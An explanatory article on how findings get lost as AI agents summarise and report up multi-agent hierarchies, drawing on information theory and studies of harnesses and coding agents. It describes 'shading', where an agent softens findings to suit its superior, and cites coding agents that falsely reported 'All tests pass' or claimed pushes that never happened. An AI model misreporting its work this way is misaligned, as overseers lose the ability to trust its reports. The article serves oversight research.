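# Information loss when AI agents summarize and report up a hierarchy

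## How layered AI agents report to one another

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task on its own by using tools. The model writes a request for an action, such as running a search or a test. A program carries out the action and adds the output to the model's input, and this repeats until the model writes an answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents more briefly in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

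By the end of a task, the agent has a record of every tool call and output, plus any reasoning it wrote along the way. The record is long, and often nobody else reads it. The agent sends a much shorter report to whoever supervises it.

On large jobs, an agent's supervisor is often another agent, and the agents form a tree. Workers at the bottom do the task. Coordinators in the middle assign the work and combine several reports into one. A lead agent at the root reads the coordinators' reports and answers to the overseer, who is a person or a system acting for one. The overseer has to judge all the work from the lead agent's report, which is the last and shortest. Developers mostly call the delegating agents "orchestrators" or "planners" and the agents below them "subagents".

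Multi-agent systems were already common in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Claude Code, a programming tool that delegates subtasks to subagents, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same task at once. A hierarchy is only one way to connect agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five and advises builders to start with the simplest one that could work.

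### Why builders add layers

The obvious reason to delegate work to subagents is speed. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Rahul Garg, 2026) describes a programming session in which a lead agent started four subagents at once. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so Garg waited about 12 minutes for work that would have taken about 25 in sequence.

The other reason is that models have limited memory. A model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the amount of text it can read at once. Windows have grown, but Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, an effect known as "context rot". Part of the cause is the transformer, the design behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other. A text of n tokens therefore has n² pairs, so 25 times as much text has 625 times as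 many pairs. The decline is gradual and steeper in some models than in others, but it appears in all of them.

A lead agent that read everything its subagents read would soon overload its context. Garg saw a small version of this when a lead agent suggested checking on its subagents and the tool it used fetched one subagent's entire raw transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. This happened twice, and the transcripts stayed in the lead agent's context for every later turn. Garg believes, based on this one incident, that a subagent is useful mainly because it keeps material out of the lead agent's context, but says this still needs to be measured.

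Wilson Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reaches much the same view from far larger runs at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. A planner there never writes code, so low-level detail never fills its context. Lin suspects that this explains why the system scales more than parallel work does. Neither author has isolated the effect in an experiment, but if they are right, builders add a layer in order to keep most of the record from reaching the agents above it.

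### One reporting cycle

The cycle begins when an agent splits its task into parts and writes instructions for each one. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, present an algorithm for this in their open-source agent software. The program scores the complexity of each request and gives simple requests to a single agent. It splits complex requests into subtasks, works out which depend on which, runs the independent ones in parallel and combines the results into one response.

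Instructions also lose information on the way down the hierarchy. Contrary to Garg's assumption, subagents did not follow the coding and design guidance active in the main session, because a subagent gets such guidance only if the lead agent passes it along. A subagent may therefore have detailed information about its own task but none about the decision its work is for.

The worker then does the task, builds up its record and writes a report. This transfer of condensed information from one agent to another is called a handoff. It often looks like a function call: the supervisor sends a prompt and gets text back. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another this way, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers. But a function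 call returns only what the programmer chose to return. According to Hugging Face's documentation for smolagents, a popular software library for building agents, a run returns just the final answer by default. A builder who wants the full result, or a summary of the run for the managing agent, has to turn that on.

The coordinator then merges several reports into one. It reads them, settles any disagreements between them and decides what its own superior needs. The merged report looks just like a worker's report to the next agent up, which treats it the same way. This step can repeat at each layer of the tree.

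### Three systems, as their makers describe them

The research feature that Anthropic added to Claude in 2025 uses a shallow hierarchy of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, each of which searches one part of the question and condenses what it finds. The lead agent combines their findings into an answer, and a separate agent then adds citations. The citation agent can find support for claims in the finished text, but it has nothing to cite for a finding that was left out. According to Anthropic's guide for builders, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns 1,000 to 2,000.

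Cursor ran a much bigger swarm for a week in January 2026 to build a web browser. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the result "kind of works". Wilson Lin describes how the design came about in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Agents with equal roles, coordinating through a shared file, got in each other's way so badly that twenty of them did the work of one to three. A single agent in charge of everything also did poorly. It stopped at random, did the work itself and declared the job finished too early.

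Cursor found that a tree structure worked. A root planner owns the whole task and creates subplanners for parts of it, which can create subplanners of their own. Each worker takes a single task, has no information about the larger system and doesn't communicate with other agents. When it finishes, it writes one handoff to the planner that requested the work. Cursor wants the handoff to include concerns, findings and departures from the plan as well as what the worker did. Planners report upward in the same way. Over the week, the swarm made 10 million tool calls.

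Cursor's planners can also open the code, so if a worker forgets to mention a change, they can still find it in the files. But many tasks, such as reviews, investigations and literature searches, produce mostly findings. If a report leaves out a finding, the supervisor can discover it only by opening the record.

Worker agents at the bottom of the hierarchy do most of the reading and writing. When Cursor later had an improved swarm rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual, workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run and over 90 percent in most. Other companies sell similarly broad hierarchies. Moonshot AI advertises that its *Agent Swarm* has one orchestrator directing up to 300 subagents, with over 4,000 tool calls in a task.

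*Patterns and problems*, from August 2026, describes looser groups of agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per accepted finding. Anyone who reads only the list of accepted findings has to rely on the arbiter's judgment about what to leave out.

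Anthropic also asked groups of agents to build an online fantasy game, and told some groups to take their assignments from a "chief executive" agent. This made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement, so appointing a leader is evidently not enough to make agents work well together. A hierarchy is easier to justify when the task divides cleanly into parts and is too large for any single agent to hold.

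### What a middle agent is told to do

Companies rarely publish the instructions that govern a handoff, but *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes them. The paper describes a supervising agent that sits between the other agents in a system and, among other jobs, condenses a subagent's report before the manager agent sees it. On GAIA, a set of test questions for general-purpose assistants, this supervisor cut the system's token use by about 30 percent with no change in accuracy.

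The prompt describes the model as "an expert Intelligence Analyst working for a manager agent". It includes the manager's request, the overall goal and the subagent's full report. The model must work out exactly what the manager is asking for, search the whole report for the answers and combine them, keeping any headings and lists from the original. The result should be "comprehensive enough to prevent the manager from needing to ask follow-up questions". The program then replaces the subagent's report with the new text and adds a note that the supervisor has changed it.

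In one example, the question was which meat appears in a story that a dog harness company published on a certain date. The subagent's report had a length of 47,902, apparently in characters, and the condensed version had a length of 1,438, a reduction of 33 to 1. The condensed version kept the answer, bacon, along with the story's address, its date and the sentence that mentions the bacon.

The prompt is careful and worked here, but it makes the manager's request the test of what to keep. The same paper includes another prompt, for condensing raw web pages and tool output, which doesn't give the model the task and tells it to treat losing a potentially key fact as worse than compressing too little. The prompt for reports has no such rule, and it doesn't mention keeping doubts, failed attempts or problems that the manager did not ask about. This matters little for the question about bacon,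 but when the request is to check whether something works, the most important finding may be one that nobody knew to ask for.

### The payments review

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new payments system is ready for release. A lead agent divides the review among 5 coordinators, each with 5 workers, for 25 workers in all. Each worker's record is 60,000 tokens long, for a total of 1.5 million. The person who decides on the release reads 500 tokens, about a page, or one token for every 3,000 in the records.

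No single handoff has to be that severe. If workers write reports of 1,500 tokens, in the middle of Anthropic's typical range, and coordinators write 1,000, the reduction builds up like this:

| Layer | Each agent condenses | Into | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 workers | a record of 60,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 40 to 1 |
| 5 coordinators | five reports, 7,500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 7.5 to 1 |
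| Lead agent | five reports, 5,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 10 to 1 |

The three ratios multiply to 3,000. Shared out equally, the final page has room for 20 tokens from each worker, or about fifteen words.

A worker agent testing refunds finds that large refunds fail in 2 of 40 tests. Both failures follow a currency change and the agent can't find the cause, but the person at the top of the hierarchy reads that payments passed.

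The worker could have fitted the finding into its fifteen words only by wasting none of them, and the importance of each part is easy to underrate. Two failures in 40 tests look like a failure rate of 5 percent. But if those two tests were the only ones that involved a change of currency, every such refund failed. A coordinator who reads "2 of 40" without the condition can't tell which is the case.

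A report can lose a finding through omission or distortion. An omission is a fact in the record that a reader cannot recover from the report. If the worker writes only that it ran 40 refund tests in several currencies, the statement is true but omits the failures. A distortion is a statement that differs from the record. "All refund tests passed" is a distortion, and so is "two refunds failed because of a rounding error", since the worker never found the cause. The second sounds more informative than the truth, and a reader could easily think the problem was solved. "Payments passed" is harder to classify. It is a distortion if the reader takes it to mean that every test succeeded, but a judgment that omits the evidence against it if the reader takes it as an overall verdict.

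Most omissions do no harm, and a report that left out nothing would be 1.5 million tokens long. The concern is material omissions, where the missing information would have changed the overseer's decision. The refund failure could be reason enough for a travel company to postpone the release, but it may not matter at all to a shop that sells in one currency. The worker has a record of the failure but may not have been told which kind of company it is working for, and the person who knows that is never told about the failure.

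The finding may have disappeared because the worker ran out of room, or because the coordinator judged two failures in 40 to be minor. These are honest losses, even if the judgment was poor. Shading occurs when an agent leaves out or softens a finding because of how its superior is likely to take it. One way to tell them apart is to keep the record fixed and change only what the superior seems to want to hear. An honest summary should stay much the same, while a shaded one will shift. The two can look identical from the top of the hierarchy, word for word, but they need different remedies. More space or a better instruction may fix an honest loss, but an agent that is shading its reports can use the extra space to make the same case at greater length.

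The first thing to find out about any such hierarchy is what gets lost or altered between the workers' records and the final page, at which handoff, and how often. The second is whether the overseer can detect these changes, since a page that omits the refund failure reads as smoothly as a page about a system with no failures.

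## When a summary can be enough, and when it cannot

Fifteen words from each worker may be plenty or far too few, depending on what the person at the top needs to know. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives an exact measure of how much information a report contains about a given question. It also sets limits on any summarizer, however capable.

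### Entropy, mutual information and sufficiency

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an event with eight equally likely outcomes has 3. If one of two outcomes is 90 percent likely, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. A report has high mutual information with the answer to a question if reading it usually removes much of the uncertainty about that answer, and none if it leaves readers as unsure as before.

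Write Y for what the overseer wants to know, R for the record and M for the report. If the agent writes the report from the record alone, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; R)

Measured as mutual information, the report cannot contain more about the answer than the record does, and a summary of the report cannot contain more than the report. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to messages between agents. The core of the proof is that whatever rule a reader of the report uses to decide, anyone who holds the record could write the same report from it and apply the same rule, so they can always do at least as well.

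If a worker's report leaves out the refund failure, no coordinator or lead agent can recover it by reading the report more carefully. An agent could guess from general knowledge of payment systems that currency changes cause trouble, but it still wouldn't know whether this system has the fault. To find out, it has to open the record, rerun the test, or hear from another worker that met the same failure.

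A report is sufficient for a question if a reader who has it would learn nothing more about the answer from the record. What such a reader would still learn, on average, is the reporting loss, which is a conditional mutual information:

reporting loss = I(Y; R | M) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | R)

H(Y | M) is the entropy of Y that remains after reading the report M, and H(Y | R) is the entropy that remains after reading the record R. A sufficient report has a reporting loss of zero.

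Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question. "Two of 40 refund tests failed" is sufficient for someone who asks whether every test passed, but not for someone who asks whether refunds work after a currency change. Sufficiency is also a stricter standard than omitting nothing material, because any shift in the reader's probabilities adds to the reporting loss, even one too small to change a decision.

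### The connector example

Even when every agent reports its own judgment accurately, a supervisor may still need the underlying evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a case where the judgments alone are no help. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely for the order and for the delivery, and the question is whether the two match.

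Each agent has half of the evidence and correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent, whichever connector it has seen. A supervisor who receives these two reports still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but would have none if the agents had reported their connector types. The reporting loss is therefore the full bit, although neither agent made a mistake or hid anything.

The same could happen in the payments review. One worker might know that the checkout rounds amounts to two decimal places, and another that the refund service expects three. Each could truthfully rate its own component as low risk, because the fault lies in the mismatch between the two.

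Sometimes probabilities are enough. Chu and Shen also describe three agents who judge whether a machine is faulty, each with a private sensor that is right 70 percent of the time. Because the sensors err independently, a supervisor can work out the exact joint probability from the agents' separate probabilities. The supervisor multiplies the agents' odds, then divides out any evidence they share so that it counts only once. Suppose a shared inspection puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1 and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent then reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5 percent. Multiplying gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice gives about 38 to 1, or 97 percent. Averaging the reports would give only 87.5 percent, because it ignores the agreement among three independent sensors.

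Chu and Shen tested these cases on language models, mainly two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In the sensor task, the multiplication rule recovered the joint probability for all 32 patterns of readings. They made the connector task harder by adding requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave it in all 60. A supervisor who always answered "no" would do about as well as the first method, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible. The Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the loss came from the format of the reports.

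In another task, the researchers varied the theoretical reporting loss from zero to one bit across nine settings. With the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts stayed within 0.03 bits of the theoretical value. The smaller model's results matched the theory less closely because it made errors in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

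### The lookup example

Workers can write much shorter reports if they know the question. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent holds a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of 64 error codes, and a second agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual has to report first, its report must cover every code. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in such a manual, and a report that is always correct needs a different message for each, which takes 64 bits. Allowing occasional errors lowers that number somewhat, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the manual. If the second agent asks first, it needs only 6 bits to name the code, and the answer takes 1 bit. With 1,024 codes, asking first reduces the total from 1,024 bits to 11.

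In the experiment, agents could deliver 64 tokens in total and sent the manual's entries as labelled rows. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a fixed program sent as many rows as would fit, without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly. When a model chose the rows, the scores fell to 66 and 69, partly because the models sent fewer rows than would fit. The needed row reached the reader in only 10 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

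These results depend on how the agents write. When a program packed the whole 64-entry manual into a compact code, the manual fitted into about 30 tokens and asking first no longer had any advantage. A report can also be sufficient in the mathematical sense and still be too dense for its reader. A 1,024-entry manual fitted too, at about 250 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, even though the message contained everything it needed. With eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25.

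Asking first also fails if the question never arrives. Gemma, a small model from Google, left the code out of its request in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse when it asked than when it didn't. The smaller Qwen model occasionally left it out too, and in 17 of the 18 cases where this led to a wrong answer, the final reader was completely certain of that answer.

Space can also run out because of how a system divides it. In one version of the harder connector task, the agents spoke in turn, and each had a third of the 64 tokens. The first speaker's guidance was to send at most two facts, although all three of its relevant facts would have fitted. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the larger model's 60 exchanges. All seven of that model's errors came in cases where a needed fact was missing, and it answered all seven cases correctly when it had the full facts.

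Telling a worker what decision its report is for works much like asking first, and it takes a few words. A follow-up question has much the same effect, which also makes it useful for auditing. But both help only with questions that somebody thought to ask. For the rest, the worker has to guess which details will matter, like the agent with the manual.

### What delegation cannot improve

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general result in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They model a multi-agent system as a network without loops, in which agents pass messages along the links and the last agent acts. Evidence enters the network as signals. Some signals, such as the user's request, reach every agent, while others, such as a tool's output, reach only one. The theorem covers any loss that is a bounded penalty for a bad decision. It states that the network's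 expected loss can never be lower than that of an ideal decision maker who sees all the same signals directly.

The reasoning resembles Tran and Kiela's, since the ideal decision maker could always imitate the whole network. Ao and colleagues also show that, if the penalty is logarithmic, deciding from the final message instead of the evidence raises the expected penalty by exactly the conditional mutual information defined above. In a chain of agents, the losses from each handoff add up.

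If all agents work from the same evidence and the size of the final message is fixed, the arrangement of agents matters only insofar as it changes what that message contains. A reviewing agent cannot improve on the best decision a report allows by rereading the report, but it can by running a test, because the result is new evidence.

The theorem assumes an ideal decision maker that reads everything, draws the right conclusion from it and has unlimited capacity. It also assumes that this decision maker has the same signals as the network, so it does not cover a hierarchy that runs more tools or opens more files than a single agent would. *PACE* (2026) points out similar limits on Tran and Kiela's argument, which holds when both systems have the same total reasoning budget and the single agent does not get worse as its context grows. The argument may not apply to tasks that need separate contexts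 or parallel tools.

Ao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 percent correctly by itself, but only 41.2 percent when a second agent had to answer from the first agent's message. Much of the drop is explained by the experiment's design, which gave later agents less information about the task than most real coordinators have. The first agent in each relay was instructed to analyze the question without answering it, and later agents saw the question and choices only through that analysis.

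The researchers also compared two kinds of message in a relay of three agents, using the same 50 questions. The final answers were correct 58.1 percent of the time with prose messages and 75.2 percent with messages that gave a probability for each choice. The gap doesn't measure the format alone, because giving probabilities in effect lets the first agent answer the question, which it was not allowed to do in the prose relay. Probabilities worked well here because each MMLU question has four listed answers and the first agent had all the evidence about them. They fail in the connector example because it doesn't meet both conditions.

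### The CEO problem

More is lost when workers start with different evidence and each must shorten its own part without consulting the others. Information theorists study this as the "CEO problem", which *An Infeasibility Result for the Multiterminal Source-Coding Problem* says Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan introduced in 1996. A chief executive wants to know about something that cannot be observed directly. Several subordinates make imperfect observations of it, with independent errors, but the executive doesn't need the individual observations themselves. The subordinates can send only a limited number of bits in total, and *Successive Wyner-Ziv Coding Scheme* adds that they may not communicate with each other.

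A large group of subordinates who can confer could average out their errors and then send one nearly perfect report. Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan proved that when subordinates are isolated, some error remains for any fixed total number of bits per observation, even with infinitely many subordinates.

Suppose the executive wants a long list of yes-or-no facts and each of 1,000 subordinates gets any given fact wrong 10 percent of the time. If the subordinates meet first, a majority vote removes practically all the errors, and they need to send only 1 bit per fact. If they cannot meet and instead forward their readings, 3 bits per fact can carry only three readings, whose majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. With 5 bits, the error rate is about 0.9 percent, and the other 995 subordinates contribute nothing. Better coding can lower these error rates, but it cannot stop each subordinate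 from using part of its allowance to describe its own errors, because the subordinate cannot tell which readings are wrong.

The theorem assumes long streams of similar observations and ideal codes, so it can't predict how much information a team of language models will lose. But it suggests that agents should compare their evidence before they cut it down. In a hierarchy like Cursor's, where workers never confer, a coordinator is the first agent able to notice that two weak signs point to the same fault. In the payments review, the largest cut comes earlier, when each worker condenses its own record and no agent can yet see which details belong together.

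### Why a shorter text can still lead to better decisions

All these limits concern the information in a text, but a real model may not be able to use all of it, as Tran and Kiela point out. If a single agent effectively sees only a degraded version of its context, the data processing inequality no longer guarantees that it will do better than a reader of good summaries.

They tested this on questions that require several steps of reasoning, giving a single agent and various teams the same number of tokens for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered an average of 41.8 percent of questions correctly across four models and two sets of questions, while the best team design averaged 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared. With only 100, too few for any useful reasoning, several teams did better than the single agent.

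Tran and Kiela then replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead of a chain of agents when 30 percent were replaced, but the chain did better at 70 percent. Few real records are that scrambled. A worker's record is more likely to be legible but full of irrelevant material, and when they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept its lead throughout.

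*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan et al., 2025) reports some cases where summarizing helps. A small model summarized long documents, and a larger one answered questions from the summaries. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, systems whose summarizers had 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o reading the records directly. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings, they were slightly less accurate, reaching 97 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy.

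The summarizer's quality mattered more than the reader's. On LongHealth, replacing a summarizer of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60 percent, while replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with a 405-billion one raised it by no more than 12 percent. This fits the data processing inequality, since a strong reader cannot recover what a weak summarizer left out. It also counts against the common practice of saving money by putting weak workers under a strong lead agent. Most of the summarizers' errors were omissions. In 64 percent of errors, the summary contained no answer or lacked details needed for one, and in the other 36 percent it contained a wrong answer.

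He and colleagues also estimate the mutual information between a document and its summary by calculating how much more probable the summary is given its own document than given the others in the set. A summary that would fit any patient equally well scores zero. Larger summarizers score higher, and the score tracks later performance well, but it counts information about the document whether or not a decision depends on it. In all these tests the summarizer knew the question, as in the easy version of the lookup example, so the results can't show how well a summary serves an overseer who later needs something else.

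### Whether subagents are worth their losses

In *Agent orchestrators are bad*, theahura, whose startup helps companies adopt agents, argues that subagents make sense only when a long context would harm a model more than losing information between agents would. In theahura's view, the lost information usually does more harm, and the gap is growing because AI companies have worked hard on long contexts and much less on communication between agents. The main example is writing software, where good tests depend on the details of the code and the code depends on the plan. Research, debugging and the mechanical renaming of files are exceptions, because most of what those subagents read can safely be thrown away. Code review is another, because it even helps not to have seen the earlier work.

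Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this comparison into a formula. They assume a task of L steps (here L is a length, not a loss) in which a single agent's chance of failing at each step grows as its context fills. Fresh agents avoid that growth but pay a cost, h, at every handoff. If the growth is steady and each agent does one step, splitting the task wins when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

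where λ is the added risk of failure per token of context, s is the length of the handoff note and k is the number of tokens each step adds. With their illustrative values (h = 0.02, which means about 2 percent less chance of success per handoff, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400), splitting pays from 22 steps onward. If λ is zero, it never pays. Anchan and Sen argue that Tran and Kiela's theorem and that of Ao and colleagues describe this last case, and that much of the apparent contradiction in the research comes from different assumptions about how models handle long contexts.

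They tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which had to keep a running balance through a ledger of transactions. When a single agent did the whole task, its failure rate per step rose from 2.7 percent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with over 36,000. In the divided version, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions and started from a short note. The table shows how often each version got the final balance exactly right across 100 ledgers of each length.

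| Transactions | Single agent | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Any harm from the handoffs themselves was too small for the measurement to distinguish from zero. But the task made good notes unusually easy to write. A later transaction could refer back at most twelve steps, and the instructions asked for the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions, so a note that followed them contained everything the next agent needed. Anchan and Sen cite a more extreme case, in which Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle in a million steps without an error. Each agent received the complete position of the disks, so nothing needed for the next move could go missing. Someone dividing up an investigation doesn't have a list of what later agents will need.

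Long contexts may also harm some abilities more than others. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction and an arithmetic problem. The model's arithmetic was almost as accurate, but it left out the requested answer line in about a quarter of its responses. An agent with a full context might therefore do its work correctly but fail to report it in the required way.

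Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has argued both against and for using multiple agents. jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) records advice from a session with Walden Yan, Cognition's chief product officer. To avoid a "telephone game", subagents should see everything the main agent saw, and the final agent should see everything from all the others. This would remove the loss between agents, but it would also fill the final agent's context with material subagents are supposed to keep out of it. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that conditions had changed and that Devin now used multiple agents for a few specific purposes. According to ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, these uses include hierarchies of agents that work on a task for a week, though training models to communicate and delegate well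 remains difficult.

Garg concluded that tasks which need the same understanding should stay with one agent. In the session described earlier, two of the four subagents had different tasks in the same part of the code, and each had to work out separately how that code was built. In theahura's terms, giving such tasks to one agent keeps L small because little has to cross the boundary between agents.

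Most of the measurements favouring subagents come from small or older models, and both losses will probably change as models improve. The measurements also score the system on the question it was given. Suppose the lead agent in the payments review is asked whether every planned test was run. It could answer correctly from short, clean reports and get full marks without learning that large refunds fail.

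## What a worker's first report leaves out

A worker can report only what it has read, and it may not read everything its tools produce. If a test prints 50,000 characters, the harness (the program that runs an agent's tool calls) may pass on only the first few thousand. Many test programs list their failures at the end, so in the payments review a cut like this could remove the refund failures before the worker saw them. An honest report from the worker would then leave them out.

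### Losses before the report

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured information loss in an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel traces. Over 720 runs, the agent's harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75 percent of the context window.

The harness cut each result off at a fixed length, and because the fields always came in the same order, the later ones were lost. Among the cut results, the list of processes that started during the trace reached the model in 99.3 percent of calls, but the list of containers (isolated units in which programs run) that were already running reached it in only 4.7 percent. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults that started a new process, but only 0 to 24 of 60 faults in containers that were already running.

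Sehgal and colleagues describe five boundaries where a harness determines what survives:

| Boundary | What they measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From tool to model | The harness cut 34 percent of results | Destroys evidence |
| From model to further work | 51 percent of 554 workers stopped exactly at their turn limit | Work never happens |
| From one turn to later turns | Keeping 150,000 characters of history instead of 80,000 raised use from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens | Adds cost |
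| From worker to the agent that decides | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing | Destroys evidence |
| From one run to the next | Nothing, because the harness deliberately starts afresh | None intended |

The 98 silent workers are the most worrying case for a hierarchy. This harness relied on each worker to report its findings, so a worker that failed to report them looked the same as one that had found nothing.

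A worker that reaches its turn limit can also mislead its supervisor, because a half-finished review may read like a complete one. A turn is one round of tool calls and results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* says that its agent-building software sets no turn limit by default, but returns an error type when an agent reaches a limit that has been set. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* adds that recent versions mark a stopped subagent's output as partial and allow the run to resume.

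Sehgal and colleagues consider only how the handling of old turns affects token use, and their evidence is a single before-and-after comparison. A worker that can no longer see an old test result might also fail to report it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that replaces old tool outputs with short placeholders. Some such measure is essential when the context window is small. With a 32,000-token window and no management of the history, about 79 percent of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, ended because the window overflowed. Some versions gave the agent a tool for restoring the original outputs, but the tool did not improve accuracy, and in 36 of the 64 settings that included it, no agent used it. The researchers scored the finished work rather than the agents' reports, so the reports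 may still have left out findings.

Coding agents also rarely check what their condensed history has lost. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of a range of them and named Gemini CLI as the only one that checks.

Another approach is to save a long output to a file that the agent can open when needed. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tried this with a chemistry simulator in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*. Three GPT models left the simulator's report unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs. They mostly answered from files they had created themselves, which held the same results with more digits. In one run, GPT-5.1 read an acidity of 2.75065, shortened it to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751, and chose the wrong answer. Changing only how the simulator's report arrived lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. Telling the agents which file to trust solved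 the problem.

A worker can leave most tool output out of its report with little loss. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates that coding agents later use only 27 percent of the tokens their tools return, and that they never use 36 percent of outputs. But the estimate counts a line as used only if the agent later refers to a value in it, so a failure that the agent overlooked would count as unused.

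To test whether cutting results causes wrong answers, Sehgal and colleagues repaired their harness and then put the defect back, keeping the model, tools and task the same. The agent named the culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired harness and in all 15 with the defect, though with the defect it made a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, so it also appeared near the top of other tables.

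A less obvious fault gives the agent fewer ways to find it. On a trace from a real deployment, the cut removed all 128 records of the kind that could identify the fault. The agent found it in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in none of 5 with the defective one. That is too few runs to establish how much the cut reduces accuracy, but two failures in 40 refund tests are much more like this fault than the obvious one.

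Lost tool output is also a problem for auditors, because the log may contain only what the model received. Sehgal and colleagues could measure the loss because they had stored both the full output and the version the model received. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment on output limits that was inconclusive because its logs kept only 2,000-character previews, so nobody could tell whether the limit had ever taken effect.

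### What reports contain in real coding sessions

The worker then has to condense the information that reached it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the session's actions.

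That figure understates how much the reports convey. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7 percent, even if one claim accurately covers twenty file edits. In another test, a model read only the report and tried to estimate how many actions of each type, such as reading files or running commands, the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Neither measure shows whether the missing actions mattered. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

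The reports also drifted toward the agent's original plan. When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions implied by its report resembled what it did, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that the agents intended this. Finding out whether agents conceal failures on purpose requires a different kind of test.

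Some reports contained plain distortions. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests, and another reported pushing changes to a shared repository when its log contained no push command. The study doesn't show how common such distortions are. A model rated 67 percent of 99 sampled claims as supported by the logs, while a human reader accepted only 36 percent, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's count.

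### Questioning readers of the report and the record

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a supervisor learned what the agent found, more directly than counting actions can, by putting the same questions to readers of the reports and readers of the record. The study, CtxGap, used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent received four instructions in turn: investigate the issue without changing any code, fix it, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers saved the record and all the reports so far after each stage, which gave 148 checkpoints.

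A model extracted individual facts from each record, with the evidence for each. It sorted the facts into ten categories, such as failures, risks and decisions, and rated their importance from 1 (trivial detail) to 3. The researchers discarded the facts rated 1, and a model turned a sample of the rest into questions with reference answers. Models acting as fresh readers answered each question three times from the reports and three times from the full record. A judge compared each answer with the reference and gave it full, half or no credit.

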